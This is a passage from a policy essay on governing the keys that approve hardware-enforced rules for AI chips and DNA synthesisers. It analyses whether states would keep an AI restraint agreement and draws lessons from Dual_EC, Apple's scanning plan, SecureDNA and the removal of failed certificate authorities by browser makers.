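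The same three could add the entry again every month, so a temporary rule also needs a limit on repetition. L2BEAT, an organisation that assesses rollups, addresses this problem in its standard for emergency pauses. A pause can expire by itself, but then a cooldown must pass before the next one, because repeated pauses with no cooldown would amount to a permanent stop. Alternatively, a blocking minority of the council must be able to lift the pause. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* gives the example of Scroll, a rollup that a small group could pause indefinitely. Only a council majority could restart it, so a minority could have kept it frozen by refusing to sign. Scroll fixed this by giving a minority the power to restart it.

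The parameter ranges in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* limit the size of a change. Suppose the synthesisers compare orders with the list in stretches whose length three holders may set between 30 and 100 letters. Someone who captured all three could make the screening stricter or looser within those limits but could not turn it off. However, if biologists later found that 25 letters were enough to matter, the three could not set that length until the full set of holders had widened the range.

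Expiry is less drastic if the device falls back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights, because no majority can take away what it allows. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes two kinds of baseline. One allows any computation on a cluster with too few chips and too little network capacity to do much harm. The other allows specific jobs that an authority has permanently signed as safe, such as running a well-known AI model. A generous baseline might make extensions unnecessary, and it would make majority rule easier for states to accept, since an outvoted state could fall back on it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

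A small scale doesn't make DNA synthesis safe, since one short run on one machine may be enough to cause harm. A baseline for synthesisers would have to list sequences known to be harmless, and any mistake in the list would be permanent. Irrevocable approval of AI models has the same problem, since their dangers may emerge only long after release. If a single government could grant such approvals, it could also exempt its own companies from the common rules.

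Instead of protecting particular uses, the designers might restrict the content of later rules, as in Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs. A ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states would be hard to define for the same reasons. A ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter, is more practical. The authority can get nearly the same result by making updates voluntary, because owners will usually install only those that give them more options. Owners then don't need to worry that a later update will make their chips report on them. But the authority can't force anyone to install a security repair, and it can't add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

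A ratchet would have to start from very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments AI is dangerous without showing them how dangerous. New chips might then refuse all large computations, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which kinds were safe. The plan would weaken over time as better algorithms made computations below the original threshold dangerous too.

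Binding commitments remove the need for a common rule-maker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scheme in which owners put their own chips under a rule for a fixed period, during which they cannot remove it and others can verify it. Rivals could make matching commitments a few chips at a time and renew them well before they expired, so that a party's failure to renew would give the others some warning.

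### Whether states would keep to an agreement

All these designs assume that states want to stay in the system. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game between two equal powers that have agreed to restrain AI. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. Once cheating is discovered, the agreement collapses and both race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

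Aarne and Petrie assume that *W* is at most 1.5 and *d* at least 10%. At those limits, a side does better by breaking the agreement only if *q* is above about 74%. If *q* is 70%, breaking it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945, compared with 1 for keeping it, so neither side breaks it. If *q* is 80%, breaking it is worth 1.08. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such a high chance of winning very unlikely.

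Aarne and Petrie base their assumed 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the 5% because the answers allowed for the possibility of cooperation and probably left out a war over AI. They justify *W* = 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *W* between 2 and 10, and a state that cared only about keeping its position would put it near 1.

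The report's main text assumes *W* is at least 1.5, but its appendix assumes *W* is at most 1.5. The appendix must be right, since a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting. The main text also gives 75% as a safe chance of winning, but at 75% cheating is worth 1.0125, slightly more than staying.

A more serious error is in the formula for *d*, the risk that would keep both sides in the agreement even if cheating guaranteed victory. The appendix gives the condition as *d* > 1/*W*, but setting *q* to 1 in the stability condition gives *d* > 1 − 1/*W*. If *W* is 1.5, the risk must exceed 33%, not 67%, so the printed formula makes the agreement look weaker than it is. If *W* is 4, the risk must exceed 75%, not 25%, so the printed formula makes a fragile agreement look safe. The two formulas agree only when *W* is 2. The error does not affect the 74% figure.

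The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and shows how high *q* can go before cheating pays.

| Assumptions | Highest *q* at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| *W* = 1.5, *d* = 10% (Aarne and Petrie) | 74% |
| *d* = 5% | 70% |
| *W* = 2 | 56% |
| *W* = 2 and *d* = 33% | 75% |
| *W* = 10 | 11% |
| Losing the race is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 61% |
| The agreement still leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe | 70% |
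| Catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0 | 81% |

The result depends mostly on what winning and losing are worth. If *W*, the value of winning, is above about 2.2, a state with no head start, whose *q* is 50%, will break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than catastrophe. If losing is worth more than about 0.72, a state with no head start again does better by cheating.

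They also claim that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join. With their figures for *W* and *d* it would not, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%, or if the weaker side offered large enough concessions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, treats the harm from catastrophe separately from the harm of losing the race, and assumes a 15% chance that racing ends in disaster. If both states fear disaster enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, and this outcome is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both would rather pause together, but neither trusts the other to do so. Sometimes the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it.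 This cannot happen in Aarne and Petrie's game, where the two sides are equal.

Fear of catastrophe deters a state from racing only if holding back reduces the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to build artificial general intelligence with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, a state that waits is just as exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the severity of a disaster does not affect its decision. Similarly, in Aarne and Petrie's game, if a state expects its rival to race, the same factor, 1 − *d*, reduces the value of all its options. They describe the game as a stag hunt, in which cooperation and racing are both stable if each side expects the other to do the same.

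A fixed *q* is also doubtful, because an agreement may become easier to break with age. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stock of computers keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. At first it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.74. As that time shrinks, each side must watch the other more closely to leave itself time to respond, and after 18.9 months the extra monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The inputs are illustrative and the results are not forecasts, but they give a reason to expect *q* to rise during a long pause.

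### Checking without enforcing

Aarne and Petrie use their model to compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, chips only provide evidence about how their owners use them, and a state that discovers a violation can immediately stop restraining itself. So the first to cheat gains little, and *q* stays close to 50%. With their other figures, cheating is worth 0.675, well below 1.

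Under an enforced ruleset, the chips refuse forbidden work. This makes cheating harder, but a state that secretly finds a flaw in the chips gains more from it, because its rivals' chips still obey the rules. The veto protects states from one another's rules, but the cheating state can also use it to stop the other approvers from loosening rules it no longer has to follow. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided that it deals with the original dangers.

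The comparison could go the other way if a few hours of cheating could give a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible at present. They also point out that a verification agreement could collapse suddenly, since everyone would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. In the model, states would be less willing to start the race that followed because it would be more dangerous.

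The argument relies on rivals being able to answer a breach by doing the same thing. This may be true of two states with large AI programmes, but if a laboratory in A prints a pathogen, B gains nothing by printing one too. Verification could help find the culprit, but only an enforced rule could prevent the printing.

Verification leaves governments with less power to abuse because the chips do not restrict anyone. Aarne and Petrie stress that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse, for example if a demand was illegal. This protection depends on courts upholding it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Petrie and Aarne wrote with two colleagues, acknowledges that a government could compel users to provide the information.

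For enforced rules, Aarne and Petrie rely on the consent of several states, licences that any one major state can issue, and a baseline of permitted computation. They would also limit the system to genuine threats to international security, have states write this limit into national law or even their constitutions, and keep enforcement off personal devices. Outsiders can easily check whether personal devices are exempt, since that depends on which products contain the hardware. The limit to genuine threats is a weaker safeguard, because the approvers would decide what counted as a threat and could all agree on a bad rule.

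Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will not build such a system unless they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments that believe this would impose some kind of control anyway. If so, the choice is between this system and a more intrusive one under a single state. That may well be true of AI chips, but it doesn't justify any particular list of approvers.

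## Cases of rules with hidden flaws, secret lists and widening scope

Approvers have to rely on whoever drafted the rule they are signing. If the rule has a flaw they can't see, or refers to a list they aren't allowed to read, their signatures guarantee very little. People have faced this problem with a random-number standard, a plan to scan photographs and a system that screens DNA orders, but not yet with a proof-checking device.

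### A constant that could hide a back door

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt. In 2006 it published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to create secret keys. An attacker who can predict the numbers can usually work out the keys. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC for short), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes communications for the US government and also advises on protecting them.

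Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly, but when the number is large, nobody knows a practical way to work it out from the original point and the result. The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator takes a secret number *r* and produces its output from *r* × *Q* and its next secret number from *r* × *P*.

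Someone who sees the output should not be able to calculate *r* × *P*. But whoever chose the points could have secretly picked a number *e* and set *P* equal to *e* × *Q*. They could then multiply the output by *e* to get *r* × *P*. Suppose *e* is 5 and *r* is 3. The output reveals 3*Q*, and five times 3*Q* is 15*Q*, which equals 3*P* because *P* is 5*Q*. This gives them the generator's next secret number, so they can predict everything that follows, while everyone else sees two ordinary points. The numbers used in practice have dozens of digits. The generator also drops a few bits of each output, but so few that an attacker can try every possibility.

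Researchers noticed the danger in 2005, before NIST published the standard. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, recounts the history in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In 2006 other researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, which should have been enough to rule out the method. Discarding more of each output would have removed the bias and, as it later turned out, closed the possible back door. NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. In 2007, after Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed how a back door could work, the security writer Bruce Schneier described it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method.

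NIST added a way to generate new points that anyone could check for rigging, but it recommended NSA's points, and products had to include those to pass NIST's validation tests. According to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), nobody seems to have used the alternative. NIST made no larger changes to Dual EC DRBG because the Department of Defense was already using it and NIST had no elliptic-curve expert of its own to challenge NSA.

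In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. NIST advised against Dual_EC within days but took more than six months to remove it from its draft guidance, as Nextgov reported in *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). Of 401 validated implementations, 66 included Dual_EC and only six had no other method, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). But some versions of a cryptography library from the security company RSA used it by default. Felten thinks it highly likely that NSA had a back door. This is an inference from the design and the leak, because the secret number has never become public.

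Much like a proof checker, NIST's validation tests checked that a product followed the specification, so products using the suspect points passed. Publishing the standard was not enough protection either, because anyone could read the two points but only NSA knew how it had chosen them. Felten wrote that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. He suggested choosing such constants in a public ceremony, by a random procedure that others can check. The drafters of a hazard specification could similarly publish how they derived every numerical setting in it.

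Kelsey, who works at NIST, describes several changes to NIST's process. NIST will list NSA co-authors as authors, whereas earlier documents put some of them in the acknowledgements. It will publish the comments it receives on drafts and answer each one in public, and it will consider NSA's algorithms only after public analysis. Kelsey thought changes like these were mostly not enough to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in independent expertise and a different relationship with NSA.

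Excluding NSA altogether would have drawbacks. The law requires NIST to consult NSA, which had strengthened earlier standards but had also argued for a shorter key in one of them. A health agency drafting a hazard list would probably want advice from military biologists, who might have similarly mixed motives. Private agreements between agencies matter too. Under a 1989 memorandum, either NIST or NSA could take a disagreement over a new technique to cabinet secretaries, who could pass it to the President, and NIST could not act until the disagreement was settled. Felten thought the memorandum might have given NSA an effective veto. The other signers of an update could not detect such an agreement by counting signatures.

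### Apple's list of known images

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a perceptual hash of each photo, a fingerprint designed to stay the same when the photo is resized or cropped, and compare it with an encrypted list built into the operating system. The phone could not determine whether a photo matched. It would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had passed a set number of matches. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies and, if they confirmed abuse, disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

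Apple could not have checked the list, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental body in the United States that may legally hold such images. In its review of the plan's risks, Apple (2021) therefore assumed that the list might contain other pictures, by mistake or because someone had coerced the organisation that supplied it.

Apple at first intended to use only NCMEC's list, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Campaigners feared that a government would force Apple to look for other material. According to the technical blog Educated Guesswork, Apple responded with a rule that each entry must come from at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions not controlled by the same government. If only one country's organisation submitted a photo of a protest banner,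 Apple would discard it.

This resembles *k*-of-*n* approval, but it applies to the contents of a list instead of an update. It fails if two governments cooperate, or if one organisation copies another's entries without looking at the images. It can also delay genuine entries. If the synthesisers used this rule, they would keep printing a pathogen that A's agency had identified until an agency in B or C submitted it too.

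The match threshold protects people from accidental matches. Apple tested 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and expected to start with a threshold of 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. If the errors are independent, 30 is enough even for a library of five million photos, which would have about five false matches on average. But the threshold offers little protection against deliberate additions to the list. A government looking for members of a banned group could add hundreds of pictures that those members share.

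Apple answered that its reviewers would see that the pictures did not show abuse. 9to5Mac quotes its argument that false entries would have no effect unless someone also told the reviewers which pictures to flag and coerced them into doing so. A synthesiser has no such reviewer, so if it blocks the printing of everything on the list, a false entry takes effect immediately.

New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* records that over 90 civil society organisations, including the institute that produced it, urged Apple to abandon the plan. In October 2021, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a paper on scanning people's own devices. They included Schneier and Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer who had sat on the panel that reviewed Dual_EC in 2014. The paper argues that once phones can search for one kind of content, only policy stops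 governments from widening the search, and that users cannot see what a secret list contains. A law could also force a company to widen the search, whatever the company had promised.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had dropped it. The following year, an Apple executive wrote that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance, as critics had argued. Since the system never ran, nobody knows whether the two-jurisdiction rule would have held up against a determined government.

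### SecureDNA's hazard list

The SecureDNA Foundation launched its screening system in late 2022. Its staff decide what goes on the hazard list. They use automated alerts to watch for new threats and update the list daily, as *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* explains. When a credible new threat appears, they add it immediately in a crude form and later refine the entry to avoid blocking harmless orders.

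The list includes pathogens that the European Union, China and other governments control, and also every known virus that makes people ill. In a test on DNA that companies had already made, the system would have denied 0.41% of genes. About two in five of these denials were for close relatives of the most hazardous viruses. The designers found that virtually all the relatives cause disease too, so laboratories working with them should already have permission. That is a reasonable defence, but a private foundation has still chosen to restrict more than the control lists do.

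SecureDNA keeps its hazard list secret because a public list would show people which newly discovered agents scientists consider most dangerous and would make screening easier to evade. The 2024 design paper says the system is designed so that nobody knows the whole list. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe a system whose curator does know it. The SecureDNA team told them that secrecy was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. In 2024 every entry was a publicly known hazard. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important, and they note that the design could be much simpler without it.

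A laboratory that needs a listed sequence can get an exemption token from its biosafety officer. The token lists what the laboratory may order and is tied to a device that confirms the user's identity. The holder can shorten the list when passing it on but can't add to it. Using a token for a public hazard notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. Synthesis companies can treat a denial as advice, but on a benchtop machine it is final.

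To compare an order with the list, the system scrambles both with the same secret key. SecureDNA splits this key among several servers. In its example, any three of five servers can do the scrambling together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The servers replace their shares regularly, so an intruder has to break into three servers before the shares change. This protects the list and the orders from thieves. In the 2024 prototype, however, SecureDNA ran all the servers itself, so a court with power over the foundation might have been able to obtain all the shares at once.

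Splitting this key does not divide the power to set the rules. Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the "singular root of trust" because it creates the root certificates for synthesisers, servers and exemptions and also releases the software. They had to work out parts of the protocol from the source code because the written descriptions were inadequate. They found that the servers could not be sure who was contacting them, which SecureDNA fixed in version 1.1.0. They judged the risk of an attack low, partly because SecureDNA monitors its users for suspicious behaviour. But the monitoring software is not public, so they could not assess how it decides which users look suspicious.

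### Censorship and surveillance

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro partly answers the fear that an approval authority will become a censor or a spy. He argues against keeping people "in the loop" to approve each action, partly because they are too slow. He wants them to define the loop instead, by writing provable contracts. The essay is mostly about misbehavior by AI systems, with little about misbehavior by governments. He also discussed the risk of totalitarianism for about two and a half minutes of a two-hour interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

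He suggests that "organizations like NIST" could write contracts for many users to share. People defined the rule in the Dual_EC affair, but one of the agencies involved had a reason to weaken it. The answer to the fear of censorship, that humans choose the specification, therefore depends on which humans choose it, who advises them, and whether someone outside can reject a bad draft.

Omohundro's approach protects better against surveillance, because a device can check a proof without telling anyone what it is doing. Omohundro also recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A laboratory could use one to convince a regulator that it had obeyed a rule without handing over its orders. SecureDNA similarly compares sequences in scrambled form, so its servers don't see what people order.

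An authority can still collect information in other ways. SecureDNA records how many matches to public hazards each certificate produces, to detect attacks. Its designers also suggest storing scrambled orders and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who could release them after a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic so that investigators could search past orders for the hazard. But the designers say that someone with a complete key can work out what customers ordered, so the archive would stay private only as long as the trusted parties withheld the keys. A ministry might decide that a lesser event justified opening it.

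*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists threats to privacy and concentration of power among the risks of controlling AI through its hardware. It proposes leaving small-scale computing alone, using controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and reviewing those controls periodically. These limits would help, but Apple's plan also had a narrow purpose, and its critics objected that a later decision could widen it. A baseline ruleset is harder to change and would stop a censor from blocking the uses it protects, but it would not prevent a rule that made devices report on their users.

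### Secret and public specifications

When a device requires proofs, a secret list causes a practical problem as well as a political one, because a customer can't prove that a sequence lies outside a list she hasn't seen. The authority must either publish the list or run a service that holds it and checks sequences for her. SecureDNA runs such a service, which keeps the list secret and the order private, but the customer has to trust the answer.

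Cryptography can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust about a secret list. For each version of its operating system, Apple planned to publish a root hash, which is a single fingerprint of the whole encrypted list. Owners could then have checked that their phones used the published list, and an auditor could have confirmed that every entry came from two jurisdictions without seeing any images. Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA has an optional mode in which the database signs a record of each query and its answer. A synthesiser company could also supply a zero-knowledge proof that an answer followed from the list with the published fingerprint.

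All these methods show that an authority has applied one list consistently, but someone still has to read each entry to judge whether it belongs there. Outsiders found the problem with Dual_EC because they could read the standard, and even then NIST took eight years to act. If the standard's elliptic-curve points had been secret, NSA's critics would have had nothing to examine. But publishing a newly discovered pandemic threat could do more harm than a few wrongful refusals.

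Most of a hazard list could probably be public, since the 2024 SecureDNA list contained only public hazards. The authority could keep new threats secret, along with which variants the screening covers. A secret entry could expire after a few months unless reviewers from at least two countries had read and confirmed it, and the authority could publish it once the threat was widely known. It could also publish the number of secret entries and how many orders they had blocked. If the number of entries rose from 20 to 2,000 in a year, outsiders would have reason to ask why, even without reading them.

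A laboratory in C would still need a way to challenge a refusal. SecureDNA shows customers which parts of an order match a public hazard, but it could not do this for a secret hazard without revealing the entry. The 2024 design provides exemptions for authorised work and lets staff remove a threat that is no longer credible, but it has no appeal process for a laboratory that thinks an entry is wrong. An appeal body would need permission to read the secret entries and the power to overrule the people who wrote them.

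## Cases of failed certificate authorities and their removal by browsers

Every synthesiser in the SecureDNA system depends on one foundation's root certificate, whereas web browsers depend on hundreds of roots, any of which the browser makers can remove. They have done so repeatedly since 2011, giving the web the longest public record of outsiders taking power away from people who hold signing keys.

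### Why any certificate authority can vouch for any website

A website proves its identity with a certificate for its domain name, signed by an organization called a certificate authority. Each browser or operating system has a list of root keys and accepts a website if a chain of signatures links the site's certificate to one of them. Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, gives the chain for his own site. An intermediate key called YR1 signed the site's certificate, another called Root YR signed YR1, and ISRG Root X1, which belongs to Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, signed Root YR. All the major lists include ISRG Root X1.

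A browser's list of trusted certificate authorities doesn't restrict any of them to particular sites. A small Dutch company can sign a certificate for Google, and browsers everywhere will accept it. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) treats this unconstrained, worldwide power as one of the biggest problems with web certificates. Site owners can publish a record of the companies they want to use, but it restrains only companies that check and obey it.

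The web therefore has a 1-of-*n* rule with a very large *n*. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) counts hundreds of root certificate authorities and calls each a single point of failure. If 200 authorities each had an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of their key in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 18%.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on the company. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar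 noticed on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August someone publicly posted a fraudulent certificate for Google's domains that DigiNotar had missed.

For weeks, attackers used a fraudulent DigiNotar certificate for google.com against people in Iran. They probably corrupted the directory that translates names such as google.com into numerical addresses, so that browsers connected to an impostor. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's own server whether the certificate was still valid, and the server's logs recorded requests from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. This is a very rough count of victims, because many people can share one address and some older browsers never made the check.

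Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers, which also held the logs, and had deleted or altered records. Some servers held serial numbers that did not match any of DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar could not individually revoke certificates it did not know existed, so on 1 September it changed its status server, which effectively revoked all the remaining false ones. An authority over the 600 synthesisers would face the same problem if it lost track of what its key had signed. It would have to list the approvals it could still confirm and reject everything else.

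The intruder did not need to steal DigiNotar's keys, because they were kept in a hardware security module, a protected device that signs on request without releasing the key. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no records of when. At least some keys were active during the intrusion, because servers were automatically signing new lists of revoked certificates. The keys that sign licences for AI chips would be exposed in the same way, because they would also have to stay active.

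On 3 September DigiNotar's board gave a power of attorney to a director acting for the Dutch state. The government stopped trusting all of the company's certificates, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that month, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not telling customers or the government about the attack immediately. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's root certificates within days, although Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands because Dutch officials needed time to replace the certificates on government sites.

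### Removals for breaking the rules

Most later removals followed misconduct or carelessness by the certificate authority itself. In 2015 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) signed an intermediate certificate for MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that used it to create certificates for Google domains. The company had apparently put the key in a proxy, a machine that inspects web traffic. Google (2015) objected that CNNIC had given the proxy the full power of a public certificate authority. Google removed CNNIC's root from Chrome but put existing certificates on an allowed list so that visitors to sites using them would not see warnings (Virus Bulletin, *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, 2015).

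The next case showed that a certificate authority could evade a cut-off date by writing a false date on its certificates. Browser makers had agreed to reject new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash method, from January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated its certificates to get round the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also found that WoSign had quietly bought StartCom, an Israeli competitor. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both in October 2016, and Google ended its remaining trust in them in 2017. Chrome now dates a certificate by a public log's timestamp, which the issuer cannot backdate alone.

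Symantec was much harder to remove. In March 2017 Google's engineers said that Symantec's partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. By Google's estimate, Symantec's roots had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates two years earlier. Dropping them overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Google did it in stages. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it began rejecting the rest. Meanwhile Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor, which replaced customers' certificates. Mozilla still postponed its final step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites hadn't switched.

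Browsers removed DigiNotar within days but kept trusting some Symantec certificates for 19 months after Google's accusation, because Symantec was so much larger. An authority that signed for every machine in a fleet would have a market share of 100%, so removing it could take even longer.

In 2024 Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, after years of compliance failures. No attacker is publicly known to have used its certificates against anyone. In one dispute, Entrust was reluctant to meet the deadline for revoking thousands of certificates that lacked a required piece of information, because the omission did not harm users and replacing the certificates would disrupt customers. The browser makers cared more about whether Entrust would follow the rules when doing so was inconvenient.

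Google applied the same reasoning in 2025 to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains that each certificate authority must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Google's complaint that the two companies had broken promises to improve and made no measurable progress after public incident reports. Chrome kept accepting their certificates if a log had timestamped them by 31 July 2025. Browsers now usually remove authorities this way because existing customers can wait until renewal to find another supplier.

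### eMudhra and the private key that was the number 4

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne told the browser makers that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Each public key was a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve multiplied by the private key, which should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. eMudhra's private keys were all below 256, and one of them was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on his laptop in under a second by calculating 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until he found a match.

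eMudhra blamed a faulty script in its key ceremony, the formal procedure for creating keys. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that the script made a weak set of keys as well as the proper one, with similar labels, and staff picked the weak set. Sectigo, a larger certificate authority, then added its own signatures to all eight certificates. Nothing looked wrong, because four times *G* is a perfectly valid public key. The keys were usable by anyone for more than 17 months before Wayne's report.

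If three of the five synthesiser key holders had generated their keys with that script, 3-of-5 approval would have given no protection, even if the three were in different countries. To keep their risks independent, key holders therefore need different software as well as different governments, and someone has to test the finished keys.

Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the eight certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update or restart. Google acted the same evening, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla and Google also moved to drop the root that had signed the weak certificates. On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website-certificate business, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate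 Authorities*.

eMudhra had another root in Chrome, with no known weak keys under it. In November Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates from that root too if their timestamps were later than 16 November. In Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), the reason is that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk stopped at the known weak keys. In effect, eMudhra had to prove its innocence. A court might find this unfair, but Google had no reliable way to inspect the other keys itself.

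Up-to-date browsers were probably safe, because they accept only certificates that appear in public logs, and no website certificate from the weak keys appeared there. Many other programs, including curl, Python and Java, use a list of roots stored on the computer and by default check neither logs nor revocation. eMudhra had revoked the certificates by 18 October, but this did not protect those programs. Jackson advised their maintainers to block the certificates or consider removing the roots. Helme warned that cameras, cars and medical devices with root lists that nobody can change might stay vulnerable until 2039.

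Mangum thinks that the smallest devices, which run on a microcontroller (MCU) instead of a full operating system, were probably unaffected. A device that trusts only its maker's root never trusted eMudhra. But if the maker's key had been the number 4, the device would have had no other root to trust.

### Who decides who stays on the list

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, the process by which a browser or operating-system maker decides which certificate authorities its product trusts. The programmes require audits and compliance with a written policy, and certificate authorities have to adapt when the policy changes. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. DigiCert has told its customers that Chrome will accept at most two active roots from each company from September 2027. In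 December 2026 Google said that Chrome intended to stop trusting every certificate authority key on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* presents this as part of the move to quantum-resistant methods.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the common rules. A ballot needs the support of two-thirds of the certificate authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. Browser makers can also impose rules without the Forum's approval. In 2019 a ballot to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398 failed because most certificate authorities voted against it, although the browser makers were in favour. Apple imposed the limit anyway from September 2020, and every company that wanted its certificates to work on an iPhone had to comply.

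Publicity is the main check on the root programmes. When a certificate authority breaks a rule, it has to explain itself in a public thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can ask questions or post evidence. In Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), Wayne attached files signed with the weak keys, an eMudhra employee had to respond, and 96 people were following the case within a week. Outsiders can see the evidence but have no vote. A removed company can complain, but it can't appeal to anyone with power over the browser.

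### The objection to American control

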